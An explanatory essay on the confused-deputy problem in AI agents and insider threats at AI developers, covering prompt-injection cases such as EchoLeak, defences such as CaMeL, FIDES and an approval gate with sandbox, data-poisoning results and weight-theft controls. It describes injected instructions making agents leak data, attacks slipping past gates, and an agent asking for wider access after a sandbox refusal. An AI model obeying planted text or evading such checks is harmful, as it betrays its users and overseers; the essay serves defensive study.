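Norm Hardy, an operating system designer, named the problem in a short 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. He described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for his debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

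The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to it, which it did. The compiler had permissions from both Tymshare and the customer, and it could not specify whose it was using for which file. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. If customers had to hand over a capability instead of just a name, they could point the compiler only at files they were allowed to change themselves.

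An AI assistant is a deputy of this kind, and it is easier to confuse because it receives both instructions and data as ordinary language. Suppose a colleague of the buyer at the invented firm can't open the price files. He plants an instruction in a shared document that the buyer's assistant later reads. If this prompt injection works, the assistant fetches the prices for him. The file permissions don't prevent this because the request comes from the buyer's account, which is allowed to read the files.

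### An email to Copilot

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker only had to send an employee an email, which she didn't need to open. When she later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it and sent private information to the attacker's server.

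Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions missed this email. Two other safeguards meant to keep data from leaving also failed. Filtering the employee's own request would not have helped, because her question was innocent.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak shows only that such a theft was possible. The same analysis describes a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail account. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft on its computers.

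TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to reach privileged data. That email came from an outsider, but an employee could put similar text into a shared document or an internal message, where a scan of incoming mail would not find it.

A year earlier, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security firm NCC Group, had argued that designers should treat the model itself as a possible attacker. A model that handles untrusted text should not have access to anything an attacker shouldn't have. Applied strictly, this rule would mean that an office assistant that reads a stranger's email could not also read the firm's price list. Many useful tasks require both, so researchers have looked for ways to divide the assistant instead.

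### Two keys and two processes

Much of the theory comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Their eight design principles include least privilege, complete mediation (checking every access to every object) and fail-safe defaults (refusing access unless a rule permits it). They also wanted protection to be easy enough to use that people would apply it correctly without thinking about it.

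Saltzer and Schroeder used "separation of privilege" to describe a lock that needs two keys, so that no single accident or betrayal can open it. This is close to separation of duties among staff. Engineers now use "privilege separation" to mean dividing a program into parts with different rights.

The best-known example of privilege separation is OpenSSH, a program that lets people log in to distant computers. Its server has to read data from people before verifying their identity, and it needs an administrator's powers to log in any user. In older versions the same process did both jobs, so one mistake in the code that read network data could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

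Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described the remedy in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). They split the server into a small monitor with full rights and a second process with almost none. The weak process handles network traffic from inside an empty directory. For privileged operations, such as checking a password, it must send a request to the monitor, which accepts only a short list of requests at each stage of the login. An attacker who takes over the weak process gains very little. The researchers found that this design limited the damage from known flaws in earlier versions, including some discovered only after the design was built.

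The split does nothing about a dishonest employee with a valid password. OpenSSH logs her in, because that is its purpose.

### A planner that never reads the mail

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a similar division for AI assistants, which he called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Even if a planted instruction fools the quarantined model, that model can't send an email or open a file.

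Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a working system based on this idea, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model writes its plan as a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs the program line by line and enforces the operator's rules.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how the parts work together. As a hypothetical example, the buyer asks, "Summarise this week's supplier offers in my inbox and email the summary to my manager." One supplier has hidden an instruction in its offer, telling the assistant to send the firm's price list to an outside address. The privileged model sees only the buyer's request and a description of the tools. Its program, simplified, might be:

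```
offers  = search_email("supplier offers", since="Monday")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the prices", offers)
send_email(to="manager", body=summary)
```

1. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the emails under the name "offers". It attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although Hardy's capabilities were the permissions themselves.
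2. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the offers, including the hidden instruction. It may be fooled, but it can only return text. The interpreter stores that text as "summary" and gives it the tags of the emails it came from.
3. Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the firm's rules for sending email. The buyer named the recipient herself, and the firm's rules allow her manager to read supplier offers, so the email goes out.

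The program has no line that sends the price list, and the supplier's text can't add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the steps in a plan made from the user's request and other trusted information. A plan may contain branches, such as one for an empty inbox, and untrusted text can influence which branch the program takes but can't create a new one.

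The rules matter when an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Suppose the buyer had asked the assistant to send a confidential specification to the contact named in the cheapest offer. The address would come from the supplier's text and could belong to anyone. The assistant would follow the plan exactly and still leak the document, unless a rule limited recipients to people allowed to read it.

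CaMeL also can't guarantee that the summary is true. The supplier's text might cause the quarantined model to leave out a cheaper rival, and the manager would then choose the wrong offer. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a critique from a security company, add that the summary could repeat a planted instruction, which the person reading it might follow.

### How many tasks can it still do?

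Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. Testers can plant an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads, then count how often the agent carries them out.

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Tallam and Miller's figure of 67 per cent comes from the first version. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), summarising the security result, says that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the benchmark's attacks.

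Most of the lost tasks fail because CaMeL has to write its plan before it has seen the data. If an offer listed its prices in an attached spreadsheet, an ordinary agent would open the spreadsheet, but CaMeL could do so only if the privileged model had already included that step in the plan.

Tests with newer models suggest that the loss in task success is shrinking but still considerable. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks involving several cooperating agents. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

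The guarantee also depends on the interpreter working correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept another team's finding that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes leaves a value marked as trusted after untrusted data has influenced it, and their extension of CaMeL has the same fault.

### When one agent instructs another

Many companies now use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a group is secure if CaMeL protects every member. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The group sent the summary, but also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

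Each agent had followed its own plan. The failure happened when text that one agent had handled as data became part of another agent's instructions. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They proved that it can occur in any system of two or more such agents that reads untrusted data, if the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another. To prevent it, they give the agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read.

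They then divided AgentDojo's tasks among groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of the five models. The average success rate fell from 12.9 per cent without CaMeL to 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with separate channels. The researchers set no security rules in these tests, so the improvement came entirely from separating instructions from data.

The 12.9 per cent average is a poor guide to any particular model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against the older GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. Participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every leading model tested, so AgentDojo's fixed attacks are probably too weak to test the newest models. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this extension, so a test by people with no stake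 in the design would be stronger evidence.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL hides all tool output from its privileged model, even when the data is harmless. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more selective system from Microsoft researchers that attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

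When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If anything untrusted went into it, the result is untrusted. Its permitted readers are the people who could read both originals:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, the buyer, the manager and the lawyer may read a supplier's offer. The manager, the lawyer and the finance director may read a draft contract. Only the manager and the lawyer may read a summary of both documents, so the agent can't send it to the buyer, even though she may read the offer.

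Ordinary software checks these labels before the agent uses a tool. One rule permits an action with real consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the choice of action. Another lets the agent send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A prompt injection can still succeed under the second rule, but the attacker can't use it to send secrets to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

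Under the first rule, an agent could take no further important action after directly reading a single untrusted email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text outside the planning model's context and gives the model only a name for it. The planning model can pass the text to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.

The quarantined model's answer to the planner can be as narrow as yes or no. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar if a supplier has requested one. The planner only needs a yes or no on whether there is a request. A dishonest supplier could make that answer wrong, but could hardly use it to send the planner an instruction to steal the price list. The quarantined model then extracts the date and time, which go to the calendar without passing through the planner.

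Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With rules, no attack succeeded against either. The rules therefore provided the security, and hiding the untrusted text recovered some of the usefulness they had taken away. Travel was an exception, because many of its tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often handled the stored text badly. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel from 41 to 68 per cent.

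The count of zero involved some judgement. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with rules. Costa and colleagues examined cases like these by hand and decided not to count them, because in some the rules had blocked the action, and in others the attacker had only changed some text or got the agent to do something the rules allowed.

The labels were also better than a real firm's would be. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so FIDES had a complete list of the places where planted text could appear, whereas a firm has to guess. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database search as an example of a confidential, trusted source. That label is reasonable when attackers are outsiders, but if the invented firm gave it to all its internal documents, the dishonest colleague's planted text would reach the planner directly.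 CaMeL would keep the text from the privileged model, whoever wrote it.

FIDES could instead label each document with the people who might have written it, but the firm would still have to decide which colleagues the buyer's assistant should trust. Labels can also miss indirect leaks, because someone who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data it has read.

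### Checking the action

CaMeL and FIDES both restrict what untrusted text can do to an agent. But an agent can also cause harm when all its instructions are genuine, for example by deleting the wrong folder. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), published by an independent researcher in September 2026, tests a system that checks each action before it happens, whatever led to it. The system assumes that the agent is hostile or that an attacker controls it.

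One design separates privileges by dividing the work into four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate applies written rules and allows the action, refuses it or asks a human. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved. An auditor reviews the log afterwards, which is useful only if the log is complete. The agent has no write access to the gate, its rules or the log.

Two early versions of the system had flaws in how they handled approval. One approved a description of the action without checking the exact file that would run, so an agent could change the file after approval. Two of seven tests of this weakness ended with a decoy file deleted. The other version let an agent use the same approval more than once. In the corrected system, each approval covers one exact sequence of bytes and works once. Jing found these faults by running attacks, after reviews of the design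 had missed them.

The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to abuse an approval and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. Jing ran them on eight variants of the system. The main results cover the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

| Variant | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% |
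| Simple rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All the checks, without an operating system sandbox | 30.8% |
| All the checks, with the sandbox | 7.7% |

The last two variants differ only in the sandbox, which uses the operating system to confine the agent's actions. The gate has to predict a command's effect, which is difficult because many commands can have the same effect, while the sandbox can stop a forbidden change however the agent words the command. Without the sandbox, even a carefully designed gate let through almost a third of the attacks, which is a strong argument for having the operating system enforce least privilege.

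The full system also refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of permitted folders didn't match the gate's. Better configuration might prevent many of these refusals.

These figures warrant some caution because they come from a preprint by a single author, Jing, who has submitted it for publication and ran all the tests on one Windows computer. The 7.7 per cent comes partly from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave usable results, and five of those (7.6 per cent) took effect. None of those five was among the five that the model had predicted, so the close match between the two rates may be partly luck.

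One of the five deleted a file outside the permitted area, which should have been impossible under the model's assumptions. In another experiment, Jing switched off the sandbox to measure its effect, and two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file. He restored the file and repeated the experiment with stricter precautions.

### Telling the model to ask first

An easier alternative is to tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to three commercial models and had each judge 150 cases five times. They permitted 349 of the 447 dangerous operations for which they gave a readable decision (78.1 per cent). Their answers were also inconsistent, with all five agreeing in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

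The 78.1 per cent probably overstates how often these models would go ahead on their own. Jing's main results count a request for human confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request, and this figure appears to do the same. A model that stopped and waited for a person would then score as badly as one that deleted the file at once. The 7.7 per cent for the full system follows the same convention, so the convention doesn't favour the gate. But the models judged a smaller sample of cases, so the two results are not directly comparable.

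Even so, a model may misread the instruction or mistake part of the request for authorisation. Jing's gate always returns the same decision for the same action, whichever model proposed it.

### What the rules still permit

None of these designs does much to stop the dishonest buyer. CaMeL is meant to protect the user from other people's text, so it trusts her own request. If she asks it to email the price list to her private address, the privileged model will write a plan to do that. A rule against sending prices outside the firm would stop this email, but she could still read the prices on her screen and copy them down.

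Similarly, in Jing's sandbox, three of the five attacks that took effect deleted files inside the agent's workspace, where it had permission to delete files. An operator could remove that permission, but an agent that tidies folders needs it. Privilege separation can shrink the area where an agent can act, but the harm within that area depends on the user, the agent and the backups.

Someone also has to write a policy for each tool in CaMeL, and Tallam and Miller expect a large company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent ones. They propose sorting actions into three levels. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money outside the company would need full checks and stronger approval. They do not test this scheme in CaMeL itself.

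A clear rule can also permit an attack. Costa and colleagues allowed their agents to send messages after reading untrusted text, as long as the messages contained no web links and revealed nothing confidential. Some planted instructions produced messages that met both conditions, and at a firm, a false message of this kind, such as "the meeting has moved to Thursday", could do real damage. Any safeguard based on written rules also depends on who can edit them.

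Some designs use a second agent as the approver. Jing cites Microsoft guidance that describes one agent preparing financial transactions and another validating them. According to an industry analysis he also quotes, a weakness of this design is that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Separate accounts don't make the agents' judgements independent. If both agents run on the same model, they may share blind spots, and a planted instruction that works on the first may also work on the second. Jing's tests did not cover agents that collude.

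Human approvers have different weaknesses. If the invented firm's rules sent one request in a hundred to a person, she would receive 500 a day. At thirty seconds each, she would spend more than four hours a day on them, nearly all of it approving harmless requests. Tallam and Miller warn that people who see too many security prompts begin to approve them without reading, and Costa and colleagues note that an attacker can also deceive the approver directly.

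The agent may also write the explanation that the approver reads. In one of Jing's tests, an agent asked, unprompted, for wider access after the sandbox refused an operation. The system denied the request because nobody was available to approve it. Jing did not test whether the agent could have persuaded a human approver.

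## What stops the staff who run a model from altering, copying or misusing it?

Jing's gate protects a system only as long as the agent can't edit the gate's rules. At any company that runs a model, some staff can edit such rules as part of their job. A developer's engineers may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, add documents to the training data, copy the weights, or use versions of the model that customers never see. An input filter on customers' requests doesn't prevent any of this, so the developer also needs controls on its own staff.

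### Altering the model

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it. Three months later, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

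By May, xAI had a review process for changes to the prompt. In its statement, xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented that process, but didn't identify the person or explain how they had done it. xAI's rules required separation of duties, but its controls weren't strong enough to enforce it. The company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the prompts so that outsiders could inspect them.

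Signed changes can prevent an engineer from altering a chatbot's prompt without approval. Each engineer holds a private key, a secret number stored on her own device. When she edits the prompt, software uses the key to compute a signature from the exact text. Anyone can check the signature, and it stops matching if someone later alters a single character. The machine that runs the chatbot loads only versions that carry both the author's signature and another person's approval. An administrator who can switch off that check can bypass the approval, so changes to the check should also require a signature and a second person's approval.

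Anthropic described controls of this kind in 2025 for the code around its weights and security systems. It made signatures compulsory, required extra reviews for some changes and put named teams in charge of the most critical files. Its model, Claude, helps review routine changes to save time.

A signature proves who made a change, but it doesn't stop two people from signing off on a bad one. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. The update had been live for 16 hours, and this time xAI didn't say that the change was unauthorised.

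Sabotage is harder to spot when it affects training, because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons and a team may spend weeks looking for its own mistake before it suspects a colleague. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, says it dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. Rumours spread online that the sabotage had affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures exaggerated and said its commercial models were unharmed, but it sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. This is only ByteDance's side of the dispute, and outsiders can't check the damage. Least privilege would help, since an intern rarely needs the power to change other people's code or computing jobs.

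An insider could also tamper with what a model learns through data poisoning, which means planting documents in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported testing this on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 planted documents were enough to teach models of every size to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

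Spot checks would be very unlikely to find so few documents. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if each had 1,000 tokens. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a one per cent chance of seeing any of the 250.

The behaviour in this experiment was harmless, and the largest model was small by current standards, so the result may not hold for subtler behaviours or bigger models. Outsiders can attempt the same attack by publishing text that a developer later collects from the web, but the developer's selection may discard it. An employee may know how that selection works, or be able to add documents after it. As with code, developers can record where each batch of documents came from, sign it so that later changes show, and have someone other than the person who assembled it approve it. These controls would do less against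 an engineer who altered the finished weights, for example to build in the kind of secret key that Ball and colleagues' theorem describes.

### Copying secrets and weights

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved documents about the machines that train and run models. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters story on NDTV.

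Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres and needed to open confidential files for his work. Prosecutors said he began copying them to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year, while he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. Google discovered the uploads only at the end of December 2023, after he had handed in his notice. The files described chips, networks and the software that coordinates them, and prosecutors did not mention model weights in the charges.

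Weights are more valuable to a thief who wants a working model at once, and developers guard them more closely. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A technical lock enforces this last requirement, known as two-party authorisation. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic expects two-party authorisation to make a single stolen account less useful to a thief, and to make monitoring easier because there is less access to watch.

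How well an approval requirement protects a model depends on who approves each request. Suppose 200 people can approve requests, and two of them would approve anything a colleague asked for. A thief who can choose her approver only needs to know one of the two. If the system picks the approver at random, each request has a one per cent chance of reaching one of them. Over 50 requests, the chance that at least one does rises to about 40 per cent, so somebody has to watch for repeated refusals as well as approvals.

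The approver also judges the employee's stated reason before she has done anything with the weights. A stricter system could require a second person to inspect every command she runs, but that would slow research considerably.

Anthropic also uses software allowlists, which let its computers run only approved programs. The company says that allowlists and device-monitoring software together block less sophisticated malicious programs. Allowlists help against an outsider who tricks an employee into opening an infected file, but they do less against employees themselves, who can copy a great deal with programs their jobs require.

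Limits on outgoing data work differently, because they take advantage of the size of the weights. The time needed to move a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave:

time = size ÷ rate

Moving one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second (MB/s), or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second (kB/s). The table compares the full weights with a compressed copy a quarter of the size, and with 2,000 pages of documents at 100 kilobytes a page.

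| What leaves | At 10 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| Compressed copy, 250 gigabytes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| Documents, 200 megabytes | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |

If a limit on outbound data makes stealing the weights take months, security staff would still have only about half an hour to notice a theft of documents like Ding's. The limit also has to leave room for the model's answers. Sending 200 bytes of text a second to each of 5,000 customers would take 1 MB/s, so a busy public service can't set its limit as low as a closed research system can.

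Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025. It hoped to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before anyone noticed. It also expected that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. Even then, the limits would not apply to a drive carried out of the building or to what a researcher remembers when she joins a competitor.

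### Using models that customers never see

Staff can sometimes do harm with a model without copying or altering it. Developers keep versions with fewer restrictions than their public products, often for good reasons. Anthropic's researchers generated harmful examples for their first filters with a model that lacked the usual refusal training. OpenAI had switched off safety controls for a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. An employee with such a model doesn't need the jailbreaks that Anthropic's paid testers spent so many hours looking for.

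Two-party authorisation is hard to apply to everyday use. If 1,000 researchers each sent 200 requests a day, their colleagues would have to approve 200,000 a day. A developer could instead approve a person for a project, with a stated purpose and an end date, and have someone outside the project read the log. OpenAI already lets its Daybreak customers limit their exemptions in a similar way.

The most detailed public description of the problem is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic tells developers of very advanced AI to account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces" and for the possibility that someone modifies a model without permission. It recommends an internal usage policy, along with compartments, controls or monitoring that make the policy hard to evade.

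OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxing models during research and closely monitoring their behaviour once staff use them inside the company. These measures should help if a model misbehaves, but they may not catch a dishonest employee, because the model could be doing exactly what she asked.

There is little public evidence of developers' staff misusing internal models. The clearest allegation concerns the OpenAI engineer whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer is also said to have used an AI tool for employees to search for documents about executives' travel. That tool apparently served as an ordinary office assistant, so the case is closer to that of the buyer at the invented firm than to the misuse of an unrestricted model. The shortage of known cases is weak evidence of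 safety, because a developer may be the only party able to see the misuse and has little reason to publicise it.

### Which insiders does Anthropic's standard cover?

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic first applied in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its security standard aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the standard, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff who work for a foreign government. In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says the new version excludes both "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised insiders, and calls the revision minor.

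The terms "basic" and "sophisticated" describe an insider's access, regardless of skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access, so an engineer of average ability counts as sophisticated if she is allowed to submit a request.

Anthropic's two-party authorisation is aimed at the staff who run its models, because only they can ask for the weights. The company had built a control against sophisticated insiders, but it did not promise that its security would stop them.

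Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many employees the exclusion covered, because the company had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant. He guessed it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also argued that criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't resist its own employees may not be able to resist criminals either. The 2020 attack on Twitter worked this way. Two-party authorisation weakens the argument somewhat, because a criminal with one employee's account would still need a second approval.

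Greenblatt also worried that Anthropic might not have met the old version of the rule, because the company changed it so soon before it applied. He acknowledged that Anthropic could have complied throughout, and that other developers had made weaker commitments. Part of his complaint was that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that it had complied.

Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are on those companies' machines. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that a team at one of these companies, with an executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams under its ASL-3 standard.

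Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud without exception. In its 2025 report, Anthropic also required its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. Another Anthropic employee said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope because cloud company staff with authorised access counted as insiders. He pointed out that CISA's definition is similarly broad. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

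CISA's definition covers vendors, so the reply is a fair reading of "insider" in general, but it is less convincing as a reading of Anthropic's standard. The standard defines basic and sophisticated insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and lists corporate espionage teams as a separate item in the same list. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers had expected 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee thought most of the excluded people worked at Anthropic, and later said that partners' staff who could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights were still covered.

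Habryka didn't think Anthropic's choice was reckless, and estimated only about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. The disagreement mattered mainly because a security promise is hard to check if its author and its readers disagree about whom it covers.

### Protection up to the chief executive

The July 2026 version of the policy is worded much more strongly. In it, Anthropic says that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should restrict everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff.

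This recommendation is for the whole industry, and it applies only once AI can replace a developer's entire research staff at a competitive cost or doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own, because stopping while less careful competitors continued could make the world less safe. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

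Under its own plan, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it built those protections to a standard that doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. At the threshold for automated research, it plans to have "eyes on everything" in its AI development. It would collect logs of all critical work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and for training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. This is a plan to detect bad insiders, whereas the industry recommendation is to make a strong argument that they couldn't do much harm.

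Anthropic goes further in one case. If it has such an advanced model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to require a strong argument along the lines of its industry recommendations, and to delay development if necessary. The promise doesn't apply in a close race, when a company has the strongest reasons to cut corners.

Controlling a chief executive is difficult because the people who would refuse his requests usually work for him. The British bank in Anderson's study had effective dual control until one well-connected manager abolished it with a circular. Anthropic has some protection against this because its board must approve changes to its policy. But the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally decide whether a report on the company's risks is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps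 choose the board, must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

Staff and outside experts provide other checks. Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Outside experts must review the report if it covers the most advanced models and the public version leaves out important information. They must also review all or part of it whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks.

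### How do other standards treat insiders?

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale for the security of model weights, from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers it should probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs and SL2 professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of the most capable state agencies, and SL5 those agencies' highest-priority operations. Reducing the risk from employees is one of the main aims of RAND's SL3, but not of Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3.

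The table sets the main frameworks and laws side by side.

| Document | What it says about insiders | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 | Security should withstand criminal groups and employees | Nobody, unless they adopt it |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Recommends roughly RAND's SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it | Google, which presents the levels as recommendations for the whole field |
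| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Multi-party approval for unreleased weights, screening and training of staff, monitoring for unusual activity, and limits on outgoing data by default | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's own plan (July 2026) | ASL-3 protections; at the top threshold, logs of all critical development work | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry (July 2026) | Malicious insiders with the greatest access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe | Nobody, though Anthropic would follow it if clearly ahead |
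| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, awareness training, sandboxes and checks for tampering with training data | Companies that sign its safety chapter |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from internal and external parties, and how they manage risks from internal use of their models | Large developers, by law |

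OpenAI's framework contains sensible measures but doesn't sort insiders by how much access they have. OpenAI (2026) says it published the document to explain how its practices match the European and Californian rules, and the headings of its security measures closely follow those of the EU code. The company says in it that access to the weights needs several approvals, but not how many people can request access or whether it believes it could stop one of them.

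The company's older *Preparedness Framework* covers its most serious risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. This is relevant to insider threats because the safeguards apply while only staff can use the model. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework and that new monitoring was adding about 20 per cent to the company's computing costs for the monitored work.

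The EU code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code asks developers to say which kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop, including insiders. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself or commit sabotage as an insider threat. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

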